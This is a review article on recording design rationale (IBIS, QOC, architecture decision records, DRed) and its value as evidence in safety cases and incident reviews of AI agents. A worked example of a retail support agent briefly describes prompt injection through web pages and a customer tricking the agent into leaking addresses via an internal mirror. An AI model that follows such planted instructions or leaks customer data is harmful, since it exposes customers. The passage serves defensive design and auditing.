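# Recorded Design Rationale as Evidence in Safety Cases, Audits and Incident Reviews of AI Agents

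## What design rationale is and how it could support a safety argument

Design rationale is a written account of the reasons for a design decision, the options the designers rejected and the assumptions they relied on. In *Design Rationale Management Research*, Lee (1992) reports a shorter definition by Tom Gruber, who describes it as an explanation that answers a question about why an artefact is designed as it is. Rationale capture means recording this reasoning in a form that others can find and use.

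Early advocates of recording design rationale expected its readers to be designers. Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991), in *Making Argumentation Serve Design*, credit the design theorist Horst Rittel with first proposing, in 1972, that designers document their reasoning systematically. They expected the practice to help designers improve their own work, cooperate with others who had a stake in it, and understand what earlier designers had built. In a safety argument, the reader is someone who did not build the system but has to judge it, perhaps after it has done damage.

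One question is why rationale capture has spread so little despite decades of advocacy, and whether AI that drafts or logs the reasoning changes that. Another is whether recorded assumptions about an AI agent's tools and likely attackers help the people who later judge its safety.

### Decision, reason and assumption

A textbook chapter, *HCI in the software process*, describes a microwave oven with a four-digit clock that kept 12-hour time. One reason for that decision may have been to keep the controls simple. It rested on the assumption that whoever set the clock would also think in 12-hour time. The people in the user tests evidently all did, so the makers didn't learn of the mismatch until the ovens were shipping, when it was too late to change the hardware and they changed the manual instead.

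An assumption is something that a design or a safety argument takes to be true without establishing it. Marshall, writing about military planning, describes assumptions as filling a gap in knowledge until somebody turns them into facts. Best Practice and Impact's *Assumptions and decision log guide* for analysts points out that they also go out of date. Assumptions should therefore have their own entries, separate from decisions, because they can become false without anyone changing the design.

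No record holds all of the reasoning behind a design. Fischer and colleagues thought a complete account was neither possible nor desirable, because designers settle some matters unconsciously while building, and writing everything down would take too much time from the design itself. They accepted that some of the rationale has to come afterwards. Lee's workshop report distinguishes writing reasons down as they unfold from working them out later, and adds a third method, in which software generates the reasons from knowledge of the domain. Notes made at the time of the decision are a contemporaneous record, while reasons that a person or a model works out later from code, messages or memory are reconstructed rationale. Reconstruction helps designers because it makes them reflect and gives a tidier result, but the tidiness is a problem for investigators because the author already knows how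 things turned out.

### IBIS, QOC and the architecture decision record

Rittel's own format was the issue-based information system, or IBIS, which despite its name is a method and needs no computer. An *issue* is a question under debate, a *position* is a proposed answer and an *argument* speaks for or against a position. For a kitchen, the example that Fischer and colleagues use, it might go like this:

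- Issue: where should the sink go?
- Position: under the window.
- Argument for: daylight on the work surface.
- Argument against: a long run of pipe.

Links join the issues into a map of the discussion. Raymond McCall, one of Fischer's co-authors, found two gaps in IBIS. It could not show that the answer to one issue depended on the answer to another, and it left out questions that nobody debated. The kitchen map in the 1991 paper includes one question that is hardly a matter for debate, the size of the family, but much of the layout could depend on it. The second gap is serious for safety because people seldom argue about what they all take for granted, so an accurate record of the argument can miss the assumptions that matter.

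QOC stands for questions, options and criteria. The textbook's example concerns the actions in a graphical program:

- Question: how should the user reach the actions?
- Options: buttons that are always on the screen, or a menu.
- Criteria: every action stays visible (favours buttons); the controls take little space (favours the menu).

QOC notation marks each option as good or bad on each criterion but cannot show that one criterion outweighs another. It also does not preserve the design process, as IBIS does. MacLean, Young and colleagues, who devised QOC, say in *Questions, Options, and Criteria* that designers construct the analysis alongside the product instead of recording how they designed it. A QOC diagram can therefore be a fair account of the choices open to a team and still be poor evidence of what the team discussed, or when.

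Working programmers today are most likely to encounter design rationale in an architecture decision record (ADR), a short text file usually kept with the code. Michael Nygard proposed the format in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). His version has a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, in one or two pages. Teams number the files and never reuse a number. When they reverse a decision, they keep the old file and mark it as superseded, so later readers can still see what the team thought at the time.

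Nygard's format has no field for rejected options and none for assumptions. Later templates added them, unevenly. The software architect Olaf Zimmermann, writing as ZIO (2022), in *The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled*, walks through a fuller one with a list of the options considered, the names of the people who decided, and an optional last section that may hold assumptions and a date for revisiting the decision. His worked example, shortened, runs:

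- Context: how should we divide the system into parts?
- Options: layers, pipes-and-filters, workflow.
- Decision: layers, because nothing about the system suggests organising it by the flow of data or control.
- Consequences: teams can work in parallel; each extra layer may cost some speed.

In the full version, the decision paragraph also includes the assumption that technology will be the main driver of change. It appears unlabelled among the reasons, although the template has a place for assumptions further down. If the assumption proved wrong, nothing in the file would prompt anyone to reopen the decision. The stricter template in Slab's *Capital One architecture decision description* has a separate field for assumptions about cost, schedule and technology.

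### Agents, and the people who judge them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. In a tool call, the model names a tool, such as one that sends an email or queries a database, and supplies the details (Shaw, 2026, *No Decision Without a Record*). In a loop, the software around the model runs each call and appends the result to the messages that the model reads next (*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, 2026). The transcript is the log of those messages, including the model's visible reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

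Tool access means the systems, data, credentials and networks that an agent can use, whether or not anyone intended it to. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, note that a list of an agent's software components may show that it imports a browser library but not whether it can email an outsider without approval. The usual security rule is least privilege, which means granting only the access needed to do the job. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, ask the public how to apply that rule when nobody can fully predict at deployment what an agent will need to do. Whoever sets the access therefore has to make an assumption about what the agent will need.

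A threat model states who or what might cause harm, by what routes, and which parts of the system its authors trust. Dutta and Moharir's threat model, for instance, treats retrieved documents as possibly hostile and tool descriptions as possibly out of date or tampered with. A threat model's omissions are as important as what it covers. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) covers only what can go wrong once an agent has the authority to act, and deliberately excludes whether the model is aligned or can be jailbroken (talked out of its restrictions). That boundary is reasonable for a paper about access control, but if a team used the same threat model to support a broader claim of safety, its argument would also omit alignment and jailbreaking.

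A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments that connect the two. A defeater is a reason to doubt any of these.

In an audit, someone other than the builder checks whether a system and its records meet a stated standard. The auditor may work for a government body or an accredited firm, and the audit can take place before anything has gone wrong. An incident review takes place after harm or a near miss, to establish what happened and why. It depends on whatever records survive, which is why Dutta and Moharir's questions for security reviewers include whether anyone could reconstruct an incident.

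### A worked example: the support agent

In this invented case, a retailer builds an agent to answer customers' questions in a chat window. The agent has to look up orders, and its tools run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment on the retailer's own servers. The team writes this record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The agent gets a read-only credential for the order database. Its sandbox gets no outbound network access. |
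| Date | 3 March 2026 |
| Owner | Lead of the support platform team |
| Reason | Most customers ask where their order is, and answering takes only reading. An agent that a customer has tricked still cannot alter an order or send data to an outside address. |
| Rejected option: read-write credential | The agent could issue refunds, but anyone who tricked it could then obtain one. |
| Rejected option: access to couriers' tracking websites | Web pages can carry hostile instructions in, and web requests can carry customer data out. A nightly import brings in the tracking data instead. |
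| Review when | Anyone adds a tool, changes the credential or the network rules, replaces the model, or stores a new kind of data in the order database. |

The assumptions have their own table, each with the evidence that the team had on the day.

| Assumption | Evidence on 3 March 2026 |
|---|---|
| A1. The database server rejects every write made with this credential. | An engineer tried to add, change and delete rows in a test copy. The server rejected each attempt. |
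| A2. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet. | The configuration file contains the blocking rule. Attempts to reach two outside addresses failed. |
| A3. No internal service within the sandbox's reach passes traffic on to the internet. | None. The network team believes it to be true. |
| A4. Attackers will be outsiders who write in the chat or in order notes. Staff and the database server are trustworthy. | Last year's support tickets. No test. |

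The entry for A3 is probably the most useful line in the record, because it shows a reviewer what nobody has checked. A careful reader can also find a risk that none of the four assumptions covers. The agent's replies leave the company through the chat window, so a customer who tricked it into reading out somebody else's order would not need a write credential or a network connection.

A safety case for this agent might claim that the agent cannot send customer data to an outside server, even if it is tricked. That claim holds only if A2 and A3 both hold. If someone finds an internal service that forwards traffic, that finding is a defeater, and the record shows which decision it undermines.

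The review line works only if someone notices the change. Lee and colleagues observe that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice, so the retailer could be running a replaced model without knowing it. Software can catch some of the other changes. Dutta and Moharir wrote structured descriptions of 13 open-source agents, covering their tools, permissions, approvals and logging, then made 33 alterations to the descriptions, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their program identified the type of change in all 33 cases. This tested whether a program can compare two descriptions, but not whether a description matches what the agent can actually access.

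### Evidence of belief and evidence of fact

The record is evidence that on 3 March the team believed A3 and had not tested it, but not that A3 was true. Even as evidence of belief it is limited, because what somebody put in writing may be more confident or more cautious than what the team privately thought. The test results in the right-hand column are evidence about the facts, but only for the day of the test and the set-up that the engineer tried. For example, the engineer tested A1 on a test copy of the database, and the live server may have other settings.

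Evidence of what designers believed is still useful. Fischer and colleagues noted that designs often rest on mistaken predictions about use, and that designers who have written down their predictions can compare them with what happens. The predictions need to be recorded at the time, because a team that wrote out its reasoning only after an accident would mix what it thought during design with what it had learned since.

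A configuration file shows what somebody set, and a transcript shows what the agent did. Suppose that in June a customer tricks the support agent into sending a list of addresses to an outside server through an internal package mirror, a machine that fetches public software for the company's programmers. The transcript contains the request and the reply, and the configuration file contains the blocking rule, intact. Both are accurate, and an investigator can use them to work out the route. Neither shows whether the team had overlooked the mirror, had known of it and accepted the risk, or had relied on a colleague's word. The entry for A3 shows which it was, in one line, and it points to a different remedy from the one for a knowingly accepted risk.

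Even machine-made logs need careful reading. Shaw tested a system that approves or refuses each of an agent's tool calls and stores every decision in a hash chain, a log in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one to reveal later tampering. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, with deliberate crashes and other faults, the log contained every decision that the system returned. It also contained decisions on 287 requests that never got an answer and on 4,548 whose answers reached the client after its two-second deadline. An auditor who assumed that every allowed call was carried out would be wrong about some of these requests. With a less strict database setting, crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received, and the chain still passed its integrity check. These figures come from one product on one laptop, so the rates mean little elsewhere, but in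 any log of this kind, a record that a call was allowed does not show that it was carried out.

Gaps in a decision record are harder to interpret than gaps in a log. Shaw could count the missing entries because the client kept its own list of requests, but there is no such list of what a team took for granted. If A3 were missing from the support agent's record, an investigator could not tell whether the team had never thought of forwarding services or had thought them too obvious to write down.

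## Field trials of rationale capture tools

Jeff Conklin turned IBIS into software in the 1980s at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. His tool, gIBIS, was a graphical hypertext system in which users linked icons for issues, positions and arguments. *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, 2005) describes what researchers of that period expected from such tools. They expected that designers would record their deliberations during meetings, that people with no training in formal notations would be able to add to the maps, and that whoever maintained the system later could reconstruct what had led to a decision. Buckingham Shum's group, which included Conklin, found some of these expectations naive in hindsight.

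### The 1991 trial and QuestMap

In 1991, Conklin and K. C. Burgess Yakemovic described their field trial of IBIS in industry. They wanted to record the reasoning behind a design while disturbing normal work as little as possible. The record was plain text, with indentation instead of links, and it grew to more than 2,300 requirements and design decisions. An industrial project can therefore keep a large IBIS record without special software. It is much harder to tell whether the record improved the product or saved more time than it took, because the trial covered only one project and did not compare it with a similar project that didn't use IBIS.

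Buckingham Shum and colleagues call the trial a limited success for the gIBIS prototype. Since the rationale was captured in indented text, the success owes more to the notation, and to whoever maintained the record, than to the hypertext. Conklin and his colleagues were still encouraged, and in the early 1990s their company, Corporate Memory Systems, released a commercial tool that let several people work on the same IBIS maps over a network. It was sold first as CM/1 and later as QuestMap. A few organisations used it for years. The CogNexus Institute, with which Conklin was affiliated, reports that one had used it continuously for nine years. These cases remained isolated, and by 2005 market pressure had forced QuestMap off sale.

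Selvin (2008), in *The paradox of the "practice level" in collaborative design rationale*, gives an insider's account of one customer, the research arm of the telephone company NYNEX. Conklin's company held a two-day workshop there in early 1992. At the workshop, colleagues who disagreed sometimes found a larger question that both their positions could answer, and the lab planned to use the tool intensively over the following months. When its members worked on their own, some of their maps stopped growing, others became so large that nobody could find where to read or contribute, and a few turned into long chains of "yes it is" and "no it isn't". Small groups that sat together and worded every entry carefully did better, but within months people had stopped using the tool over the network.

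### Compendium and its facilitators

Selvin and his colleague Maarten Sierhuis continued by doing the mapping for other people, as a consulting service inside the company. They worked in hundreds of sessions and in 1998 began to write their own software, Compendium. It kept the IBIS icons and added templates, ready-made sets of questions for a familiar kind of problem.

The method depends on a facilitator who maps the discussion on a shared screen as it happens. Buckingham Shum and colleagues regard this as the way to overcome the capture problem, because participants benefit from the map immediately. They noticed that participants became unhappy when the facilitator missed their contributions. Points on the screen were harder to ignore when the group made its decision.

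Client teams were happy to have a facilitator, and demand for the service grew so much that the company had to hire an outside firm and train its consultants. Few people wanted to become facilitators themselves. Selvin and his colleagues trained several dozen people in two-day workshops, but most tried the method in a meeting or two, fell behind the conversation and gave up. Software engineers objected that Compendium was not a proper modelling tool and that the job required them to act as facilitators. At the Center for Creative Leadership, which had plenty of skilled facilitators, people found it too technical. Selvin described growth in live mapping itself as "somewhere between slow and nonexistent", although people had downloaded the software more than 40,000 times by June 2008.

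Some Compendium maps came close to being safety arguments. In one worked example, Buckingham Shum and colleagues try to argue that a personnel system gives its data only to human resources staff. The first attempt fails because nothing establishes that the system's users are human resources staff, so the analyst adds a login and an access check to the design and argues the case again. An analyst could question components indefinitely, so at some point they have to trust that one behaves as described. They record this decision in the argument as a *trust assumption*. Assumption A3 in the support agent's record, that no internal service forwards traffic to the internet, would be one. The example is small and was meant to illustrate the tool, so it isn't evidence that a busy team would write such an assumption down.

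A later addition linked the maps to video. *From gIBIS to MEMETIC*, by Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, describes a system in which a reader selects an argument on the map and plays the meeting recording from the point when somebody made it. An investigator could use this to compare the mapper's summary with what people said.

### Why writing rationale is hard to learn

Simon Buckingham Shum used video to study software designers who were learning QOC on paper. He found that they had to manage four mental tasks at once, which he called unbundling, classification, naming and structuring.

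Suppose that a designer of the support agent says, "Courier websites are out, somebody could plant instructions there, and the nightly import is fresh enough anyway." To record this in QOC, she first has to separate the two options and two reasons it contains. She classifies each piece as a question, an option or a criterion, and finds that she never stated the question, which is how the agent should get tracking data. She gives each piece a short name that a stranger will understand. Finally, she links both options to the question and marks each against the criteria "keeps hostile text out" and "up to date", by which time her colleagues have probably moved on to another topic.

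Buckingham Shum and colleagues think this effort helps people understand a problem better, because the notation makes them draw distinctions they would otherwise leave vague. This benefits the designer who does the work. A reader who only needs to know what the team assumed would be served just as well if somebody else had done it.

Buckingham Shum (1995) concluded from a second study that the notation's layout of competing options is inappropriate when designers are developing a single complex idea in depth. If a form required such a team to list rejected options, the team would probably supply alternatives that nobody had seriously considered, and a later reader could not tell them from real ones.

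### Who pays and who benefits

Practice can help with the four tasks, but it doesn't give designers a reason to practise. Grudin argued in 1988 that software for groups fails when one person does the extra work and another gets the benefit. He discussed automatic meeting scheduling, which works only if people keep electronic calendars. He suggested aiming it at groups that already used these calendars consistently, and thought that more people might keep one if organisations recognised how much they were losing through inefficient scheduling.

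Recording design rationale takes the designer's time and attention immediately, often in the middle of a difficult problem, while the reader may be a stranger who comes years later with a question nobody foresaw. Buckingham Shum and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect careful rationale from designers under these conditions, so they insist that a tool must be useful in the meeting itself. Safety reviews widen the gap between who does the work and who benefits, because the person who benefits may be an auditor or investigator looking for the designer's mistakes.

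In *Design Rationale* (2006), Horner and Atwood asked why far more papers describe rationale systems than describe successes. They examined how a reason passes from one designer to another and found obstacles at each stage.

The first limits are cognitive. Designers can't consider every option, so they settle for a satisfactory one, and even a perfect record of their thinking would be incomplete. More is lost during capture, because some decisions are made in informal conversations where nobody takes notes, and others are unconscious, as Fischer and colleagues had already noted. If the team writes its record afterwards, it no longer has the surroundings that would have helped people remember.

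Retrieval is difficult because designers have to guess what later readers will want to know. Structured forms are easier to search than free text but take longer to fill in. Even when a reader finds an entry, the reason it gives was for a particular problem and may not hold for the new one. Designers also don't find out whether their entries helped anyone.

Organisational limits affect all of these stages. The makers of a rationale tool have little control over what an employer rewards, and every new application is one more thing to learn. Horner and Atwood also note that if readers find a system too much effort, they stop using it, and designers then see no point in adding to it.

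Making capture easier does not necessarily solve this. Horner and Atwood warned that reducing the designer's work often adds to the reviewer's, because the reviewer receives a record too incomplete or inaccurate to use. The same could happen when AI drafts the record.

### Reasons left out on purpose

People sometimes leave rationale out of the record deliberately, and Horner and Atwood list several motives. A company may want to keep its reasoning from competitors, and officials may fear the political consequences of publishing theirs. People who have worked around an official procedure have a reason not to document the workaround. Individual designers may not want others to examine their reasoning later, especially if something they wrote could count against them. People who disagree in a meeting may also say nothing to avoid seeming confrontational, so the record of the meeting would not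 include their objections.

Designers who are short of time leave out whatever seems minor. Deliberate omission is a worse problem for a safety reviewer, because designers who fear blame leave out the doubts the reviewer needs to know about. In the support agent's record, the team wrote that it had gone ahead without evidence for A3. An engineer who expected to be blamed for that decision could have left out the row or written that the network team had confirmed A3. Either change would have made the record look more reassuring while hiding the lack of evidence from the reviewer.

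Horner and Atwood recommend giving designers a sense of security through privacy controls in the tool and narrower access where readers might misinterpret the reasons. Designers might well write franker notes as a result. But auditors and investigators would be among the readers they most wanted to exclude, so these protections could also make the record useless as evidence. Video raises the same difficulty, and Buckingham Shum and colleagues name privacy and litigation among the reasons a team might not want a replayable record of its meetings.

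Horner and Atwood did not measure how often people deliberately omit reasons. They argued from theories of design and earlier papers, and did not compare any record with what its writers had privately thought. Such a comparison would be difficult because people with a lot to hide would have little reason to take part.

### Optimists, critics and the missing comparison

Buckingham Shum and colleagues reviewed more than 15 years of work with gIBIS, QuestMap and Compendium and were cautiously optimistic. They argued that people can learn to make maps with these tools, and that their colleagues value the maps during and after meetings. They compared the skill to playing a musical instrument and blamed early researchers for not investing enough in teaching it. They also acknowledged that much of their evidence was anecdotal and came from practitioners with no interest in writing research papers.

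Forty years after design rationale began, Branham, Harrison and McCrickard were much harsher in *Making Design Rationale Matter*. They argued that the field had made itself irrelevant by neglecting the practical settings it was meant to serve. Rittel had tried IBIS in three field pilots before he published on it, but his successors mostly built new systems instead of testing the ones they had, and usually ran any tests in a laboratory. These researchers urged attention to users but had paid little attention to the designers who were meant to use their tools. As a result, nobody had established that rationale tools were useful or even usable.

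The criticism fits much of the literature, but neglect of practical settings can't explain what happened with Selvin's group. The group spent years in ordinary business meetings, changed its software to suit the work and had clients asking for more, yet the practice did not spread. Grudin's argument explains this better, since the clients got the maps without having to learn how to make them.

Branham and colleagues make a stronger case about the lack of proof. The people who reported on these tools had usually built them and trained the users, and had often run the meetings. A difficult meeting may have gone well because of the map or because an able facilitator had the group's attention. To separate the two, researchers would have had to compare these meetings with ones where equally able facilitators used a flipchart. Without that comparison, a success under a committed champion shows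 that the method can work, but not how much it contributed or whether people would keep using it after the champion left.

The failures are in some ways more informative. The trainees at NYNEX and its successors had working software, free instruction and experts nearby, yet most stopped using the software after a meeting or two. Teams with less help would probably do no better with a similar tool.

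### DRed at Rolls-Royce

The clearest lasting success in industry is DRed, the Design Rationale editor, which engineers at the University of Cambridge developed for the aerospace companies Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems. DRed also descends from IBIS, with positions renamed as answers. Bracewell and Wallace (2003), in *A Tool for Capturing Design Rationale*, first considered using QuestMap but rejected it because each icon had room for a label of only five or six words, and the full text was hidden until the reader clicked on it. Designers would have had to summarise every thought, and a printed map would have left out most of the content. In DRed, the boxes grow to fit the text, and the charts print in full.

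Bracewell wrote DRed and gave it to six designers at Rolls-Royce and one at BAE Systems to use in their daily work. He released eight versions in about eight months, revising each in response to their feedback. For example, they asked for a way to put drawings and screen captures among the arguments. Installing the program was a problem because both companies had outsourced their computer support and an official installation would have been slow and very expensive. DRed ran on separate computers next to the designers' own until Bracewell found that it could run straight from a CD.

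Rolls-Royce designers already had to write a report explaining each design, and they could paste DRed charts into it. Capturing rationale therefore replaced some of that work, which partly answers Grudin's objection. They also made the charts without a facilitator. Eureka's *Colouring the path to design success* reported a roll-out to 600 Rolls-Royce designers, with a two-and-a-half-hour course, and said the company had made DRed mandatory for all design reviews.

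According to the University of Cambridge's *The Decision Rationale Editor (DRed)*, Rolls-Royce recommended the tool for 19 of the 33 steps in designing the Trent XWB engine. By 2013 it was part of the engineering system for all of the company's roughly 14,500 engineers, though far fewer may have used it regularly. The university, which wrote this account to demonstrate the impact of its own research, credits the tool's adoption to support from the company's chief designer, the involvement of working designers in the trials and the program's ease of use. Typical research prototypes lack these advantages, but they also lack an order from management to use them, and nobody can tell from the roll-out which factor mattered most.

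*Evaluation of DRed a way of capturing and structuring engineering processes* (Aurisicchio, Bracewell and Wallace, 2006) compared four DRed folders with four of the older reports, which designers had written after finishing the work.

| Average per document | DRed folders | Older reports |
|---|---|---|
| Answers recorded per issue | 2 | 1.5 |
| Arguments recorded per answer | 2 | 1 |

The researchers chose the four DRed folders for their detail and accuracy, and this alone could explain the difference. Counting arguments also does not show whether those arguments determined the decision.

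Their analysis of how six designers linked the boxes in a larger set of charts is more useful for safety. The designers very often attached arguments to answers but rarely attached a new question or a further argument to an argument. Each of those two kinds of link made up less than 5% of the total. The charts therefore gave reasons for and against an option but seldom recorded doubts about those reasons, and such doubts would be defeaters in a safety case.

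After an incident in 2004, the 80-person service engineering department at Rolls-Royce also adopted DRed as its standard tool for investigations, a use its makers had not originally planned. The University of Cambridge describes two of these investigations. In January 2008 a British Airways Boeing 777 crash-landed at Heathrow when its Trent 800 engines did not respond to a demand for power. Over the following year the engineers built a large network of charts, which they printed and hung at meetings with the other organisations involved, until they had narrowed the possible causes to a single testable hypothesis. In November 2010 a disc in a Trent 900 engine broke apart on a Qantas Airbus A380 after take-off from Singapore, and a team of about 300 engineers used DRed to explore how the failure could have happened and to record the evidence.

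In both investigations, the charts recorded the investigators' reasoning about the failure as they worked, not the designers' reasons for building the engines as they did. The Trent 800 was in service years before DRed existed, so for that engine the investigators could not have had charts of the designers' reasoning to consult.

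## Surveys, reader studies and counts of decision records

The field trials studied particular tools, usually with their inventors nearby. For *A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale*, Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues (2008) asked software designers what they did in their ordinary work, with whatever tools they had. The answers date from 2005 or earlier, before Nygard proposed the ADR.

The researchers invited 171 industry contacts and postgraduate students, who forwarded the invitation to an estimated 376 other people. Of the 127 who replied, 41 did not finish the questionnaire and five had too little experience. The remaining 81 had worked in IT for 17 years on average, and about two-thirds lived in Australia or New Zealand.

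### What designers report recording

On a five-point scale, 85% of the designers gave one of the top two ratings to the importance of rationale in justifying design choices, and 80% said that they often or always considered alternatives. About 63% said that they documented their rationale completely, but 43% often recorded the options they had discarded, and 36% seldom or never did. Therefore, at least a fifth of the respondents considered their documentation complete but did not often record discarded options.

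Tang and colleagues also asked about nine kinds of reason. The table gives the share of designers who chose one of the top two points on each scale.

| Kind of reason | Important | Often used | Often recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| Assumptions | 74% | 64% | 79% |
| Benefits | 90% | 85% | 69% |
| Complexity | 72% | 70% | 51% |
| Trade-offs between options | 64% | 64% | 49% |
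| Certainty that the design would work | 85% | 85% | 47% |
| Cost | 78% | 69% | 46% |
| Certainty that the team could build it | 77% | 77% | 40% |
| Weaknesses | 62% | 56% | 36% |

Assumptions are the only kind of rationale that more designers recorded often than used often. The survey did not cover what the assumptions were about, so it is unclear whether this finding is encouraging for safety work. Four in five respondents spent part of their time analysing requirements or tenders, and a supplier bidding for a contract has a commercial motive to list assumptions such as "the client will provide the servers". If many of the recorded assumptions were of this sort, they would be of little use to a safety reviewer.

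The gap between use and recording was widest for certainty. Most designers considered how sure they were that a design would work, but fewer than half often wrote it down. In the support agent's record, such a designer might have entered A3 (no internal service passes traffic to the internet) but left "None" out of the evidence column. Designers recorded weaknesses least often of all. Tang and colleagues suggested, as a hypothesis for later research, that designers prefer to present good news.

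When asked why they left rationale out, 61% of the designers named a lack of time or budget, 42% said that no standard required it and 30% had no suitable tool. Only 10% thought recording it was useless, and 5% were unaware of the need. Those answers fit Grudin's argument about who does the work and who benefits, since people can value a record and still lack the time to write it. A few respondents added other reasons, including the fear of starting a long cycle of design review and the lack of any formal review. Of all respondents, 35% worked in organisations where architects from outside a project never reviewed its design, so a designer there who recorded a weakness could have expected few readers.

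These figures probably overstate how much designers record. People who care about rationale were more likely to answer, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody compared the answers with the designers' documents. The survey also could not show whether a stranger could follow the rationale that designers did record.

*Design rationale: Researching under uncertainty* (Burge, 2008) reviewed evaluations of rationale systems. After more than 30 years of research, many, possibly most, of the projects had received little or no empirical evaluation, and there was little evidence to persuade designers who doubted that recording rationale was worth their time. Few studies had examined what practitioners needed from rationale, so Burge ran a pilot survey asking software developers how they would use it and what the obstacles were.

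### Karsenty's 41%

In 1996, Karsenty gave designers documents that described an earlier design and the reasons for it, and examined which of their questions the documents answered. Horner and Atwood report that questions about rationale were by far the most frequent in the study's design evaluation meetings, and that the documents answered 41% of those questions.

Some of the gap arose because the analysts who wrote the documents had not recorded a question, an option or a criterion. Other causes were an inadequate method and a lack of understanding. The support agent's record would leave a reader's questions unanswered for similar reasons. A reviewer might ask why the courier data arrives nightly instead of hourly, a question nobody on the team had raised. She might ask why the agent could not query one approved courier through a filter, an option the record does not mention. Or she might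 ask how much the team cared about fresh tracking data compared with security. If the team had used QOC, the notation would have had no place for the answer.

Later researchers disagree about what Karsenty measured. Sutcliffe and Ryan (1997), in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, report that 41% of all the designers' questions were answered, and that the unanswered 59% included questions about interface properties and how the artefact worked. They describe the design as a mechanical engineering problem, whereas Falessi, Cantone and Becker (2006), in *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making*, describe it as a nine-month-old software project.

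How bad the result is depends on which account of the questions is right. A document about reasons isn't meant to explain how a part works, so if many of the unanswered 59% were questions of that kind, the documents served their purpose better than the figure suggests. Horner and Atwood's account seems more likely, because missing options and criteria would explain a failure to answer questions about rationale but not questions about how a part works. In either case, the 41% comes from one set of documents about one design, so it shouldn't be taken as the rate at which records in general answer readers' questions.

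Even at 41%, the documents would have saved a new designer from asking the original designers many questions. That may be enough for a reader who can still call the original team. An investigator may be unable to reach them, or may get answers influenced by the incident.

### Whether rationale helps people change software

Bratthall, Johansson and Regnell (2000) tested whether documented design rationale helps people change a system, in a controlled experiment with 17 participants from industry and universities. The participants worked through realistic changes to two complex embedded systems, with or without a document explaining the reasons for the architecture. People with the document worked significantly faster and made fewer mistakes on one system, but the results for the other were inconclusive. Falessi and colleagues, who cite the experiment as the closest to their own, read it as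 favourable to rationale but note that only part of the improvement was statistically significant.

The document in that experiment was reconstructed rationale. It could still help because somebody changing a program needs a correct account of how its parts depend on one another, regardless of when the author worked that out. The timing would matter to an investigator.

Falessi and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 50 master's students in Rome. In the scenario, the students took over the design of a hospital management system after its requirements had changed and its original designers had left. Each student first made two decisions alone, one with a record of the rationale behind the previous decision and one with only the previous decision itself. Teams of five then reconsidered their members' decisions.

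| | With rationale | Without rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, individuals | 86% | 64% |
| Correct decisions, teams | 67% | 11% |
| Average time, individuals | 11 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Average time, teams | 17 minutes | 19 minutes |

Both differences in correctness were statistically significant, but neither difference in time was. The team difference in correctness is large but rests on very few cases. The percentages correspond to six of nine teams with rationale and one of nine without. Each team decision combined five linked decisions, and the researchers discarded a tenth team because its members had rounded their times.

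The form of the record may explain much of the benefit. It gave each objective a weight for its importance and each option a score for how well it met that objective. The benefit of an option is the sum of the products:

benefit = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

Suppose the support agent's team had used this method for courier data, with a weight of 5 for keeping hostile text out and 2 for having fresh data. The nightly import scores 5 and 3, which gives 25 + 6 = 31. Live access to the couriers' websites scores 1 and 5, which gives 5 + 10 = 15, so the import wins. If the company later swaps the two weights, the import gets 10 + 15 = 25 and live access gets 2 + 25 = 27. Somebody with the record can change two numbers and see that the decision should be reopened, but would have to start again if the team had recorded only that it chose an import.

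The experimenters scored the most popular answer as correct, after judging that it was also the most useful. Their records were complete and up to date, and the students had just had eleven hours of training. A busy team's records are seldom that good, so the gain is probably closer to the most that such records can offer than to what a typical maintainer would get. The experiment also compared rationale with no explanation at all, and ordinary documentation of the same length might have helped the students too.

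During training, a record took an average of 17 minutes to write from scratch and three minutes to update after a change in requirements. A student making a decision alone needed only about ten minutes. Falessi, Briand and colleagues later accepted, in *The value of design rationale information*, that full documentation is typically too expensive to write, maintain or read for systematic use in industry, and investigated writing less of it. Spending 17 minutes on a record is reasonable for a decision about an agent's credentials, but impractical for every small choice a programmer makes in a day.

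### Nygard's short record and the GitHub counts

Nygard's 2011 proposal required much less. Programmers could fill in his template with the programs they already used, without learning a notation or bringing in a facilitator. Templates for recording decisions already existed, and Tang and colleagues cite one from 2005. Red Hat's *Architecture decision records* describes the problem Nygard had identified, which is that agile teams often make decisions on the fly, the reasons stay in one developer's head, and newcomers don't know why the software is built as it is. *Lore* (2026), which proposes a different way to record decisions about code, reports that government bodies and large companies have since adopted ADRs.

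In *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023) counted architecture decision records (ADRs) on GitHub, the largest public host of software projects. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), they searched public repositories, which store a project's files and the history of every change, for Markdown text files that contained the word "decision" and had "arch", "adr", "design" or "decision" in their path. They then removed false matches and duplicates by hand, which left 921 repositories with at least one ADR.

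Buchgeher and colleagues found that adoption of architecture decision records (ADRs) was low but rose every year. About half of the repositories held between one and five records, and they inferred that the owners of these repositories had tried ADRs without definitely adopting them. In projects that used ADRs more systematically, two or more people wrote them over a longer period. Most repositories used Nygard's template, which has no headings for assumptions or rejected options, so a team could fill in every heading and still leave these out.

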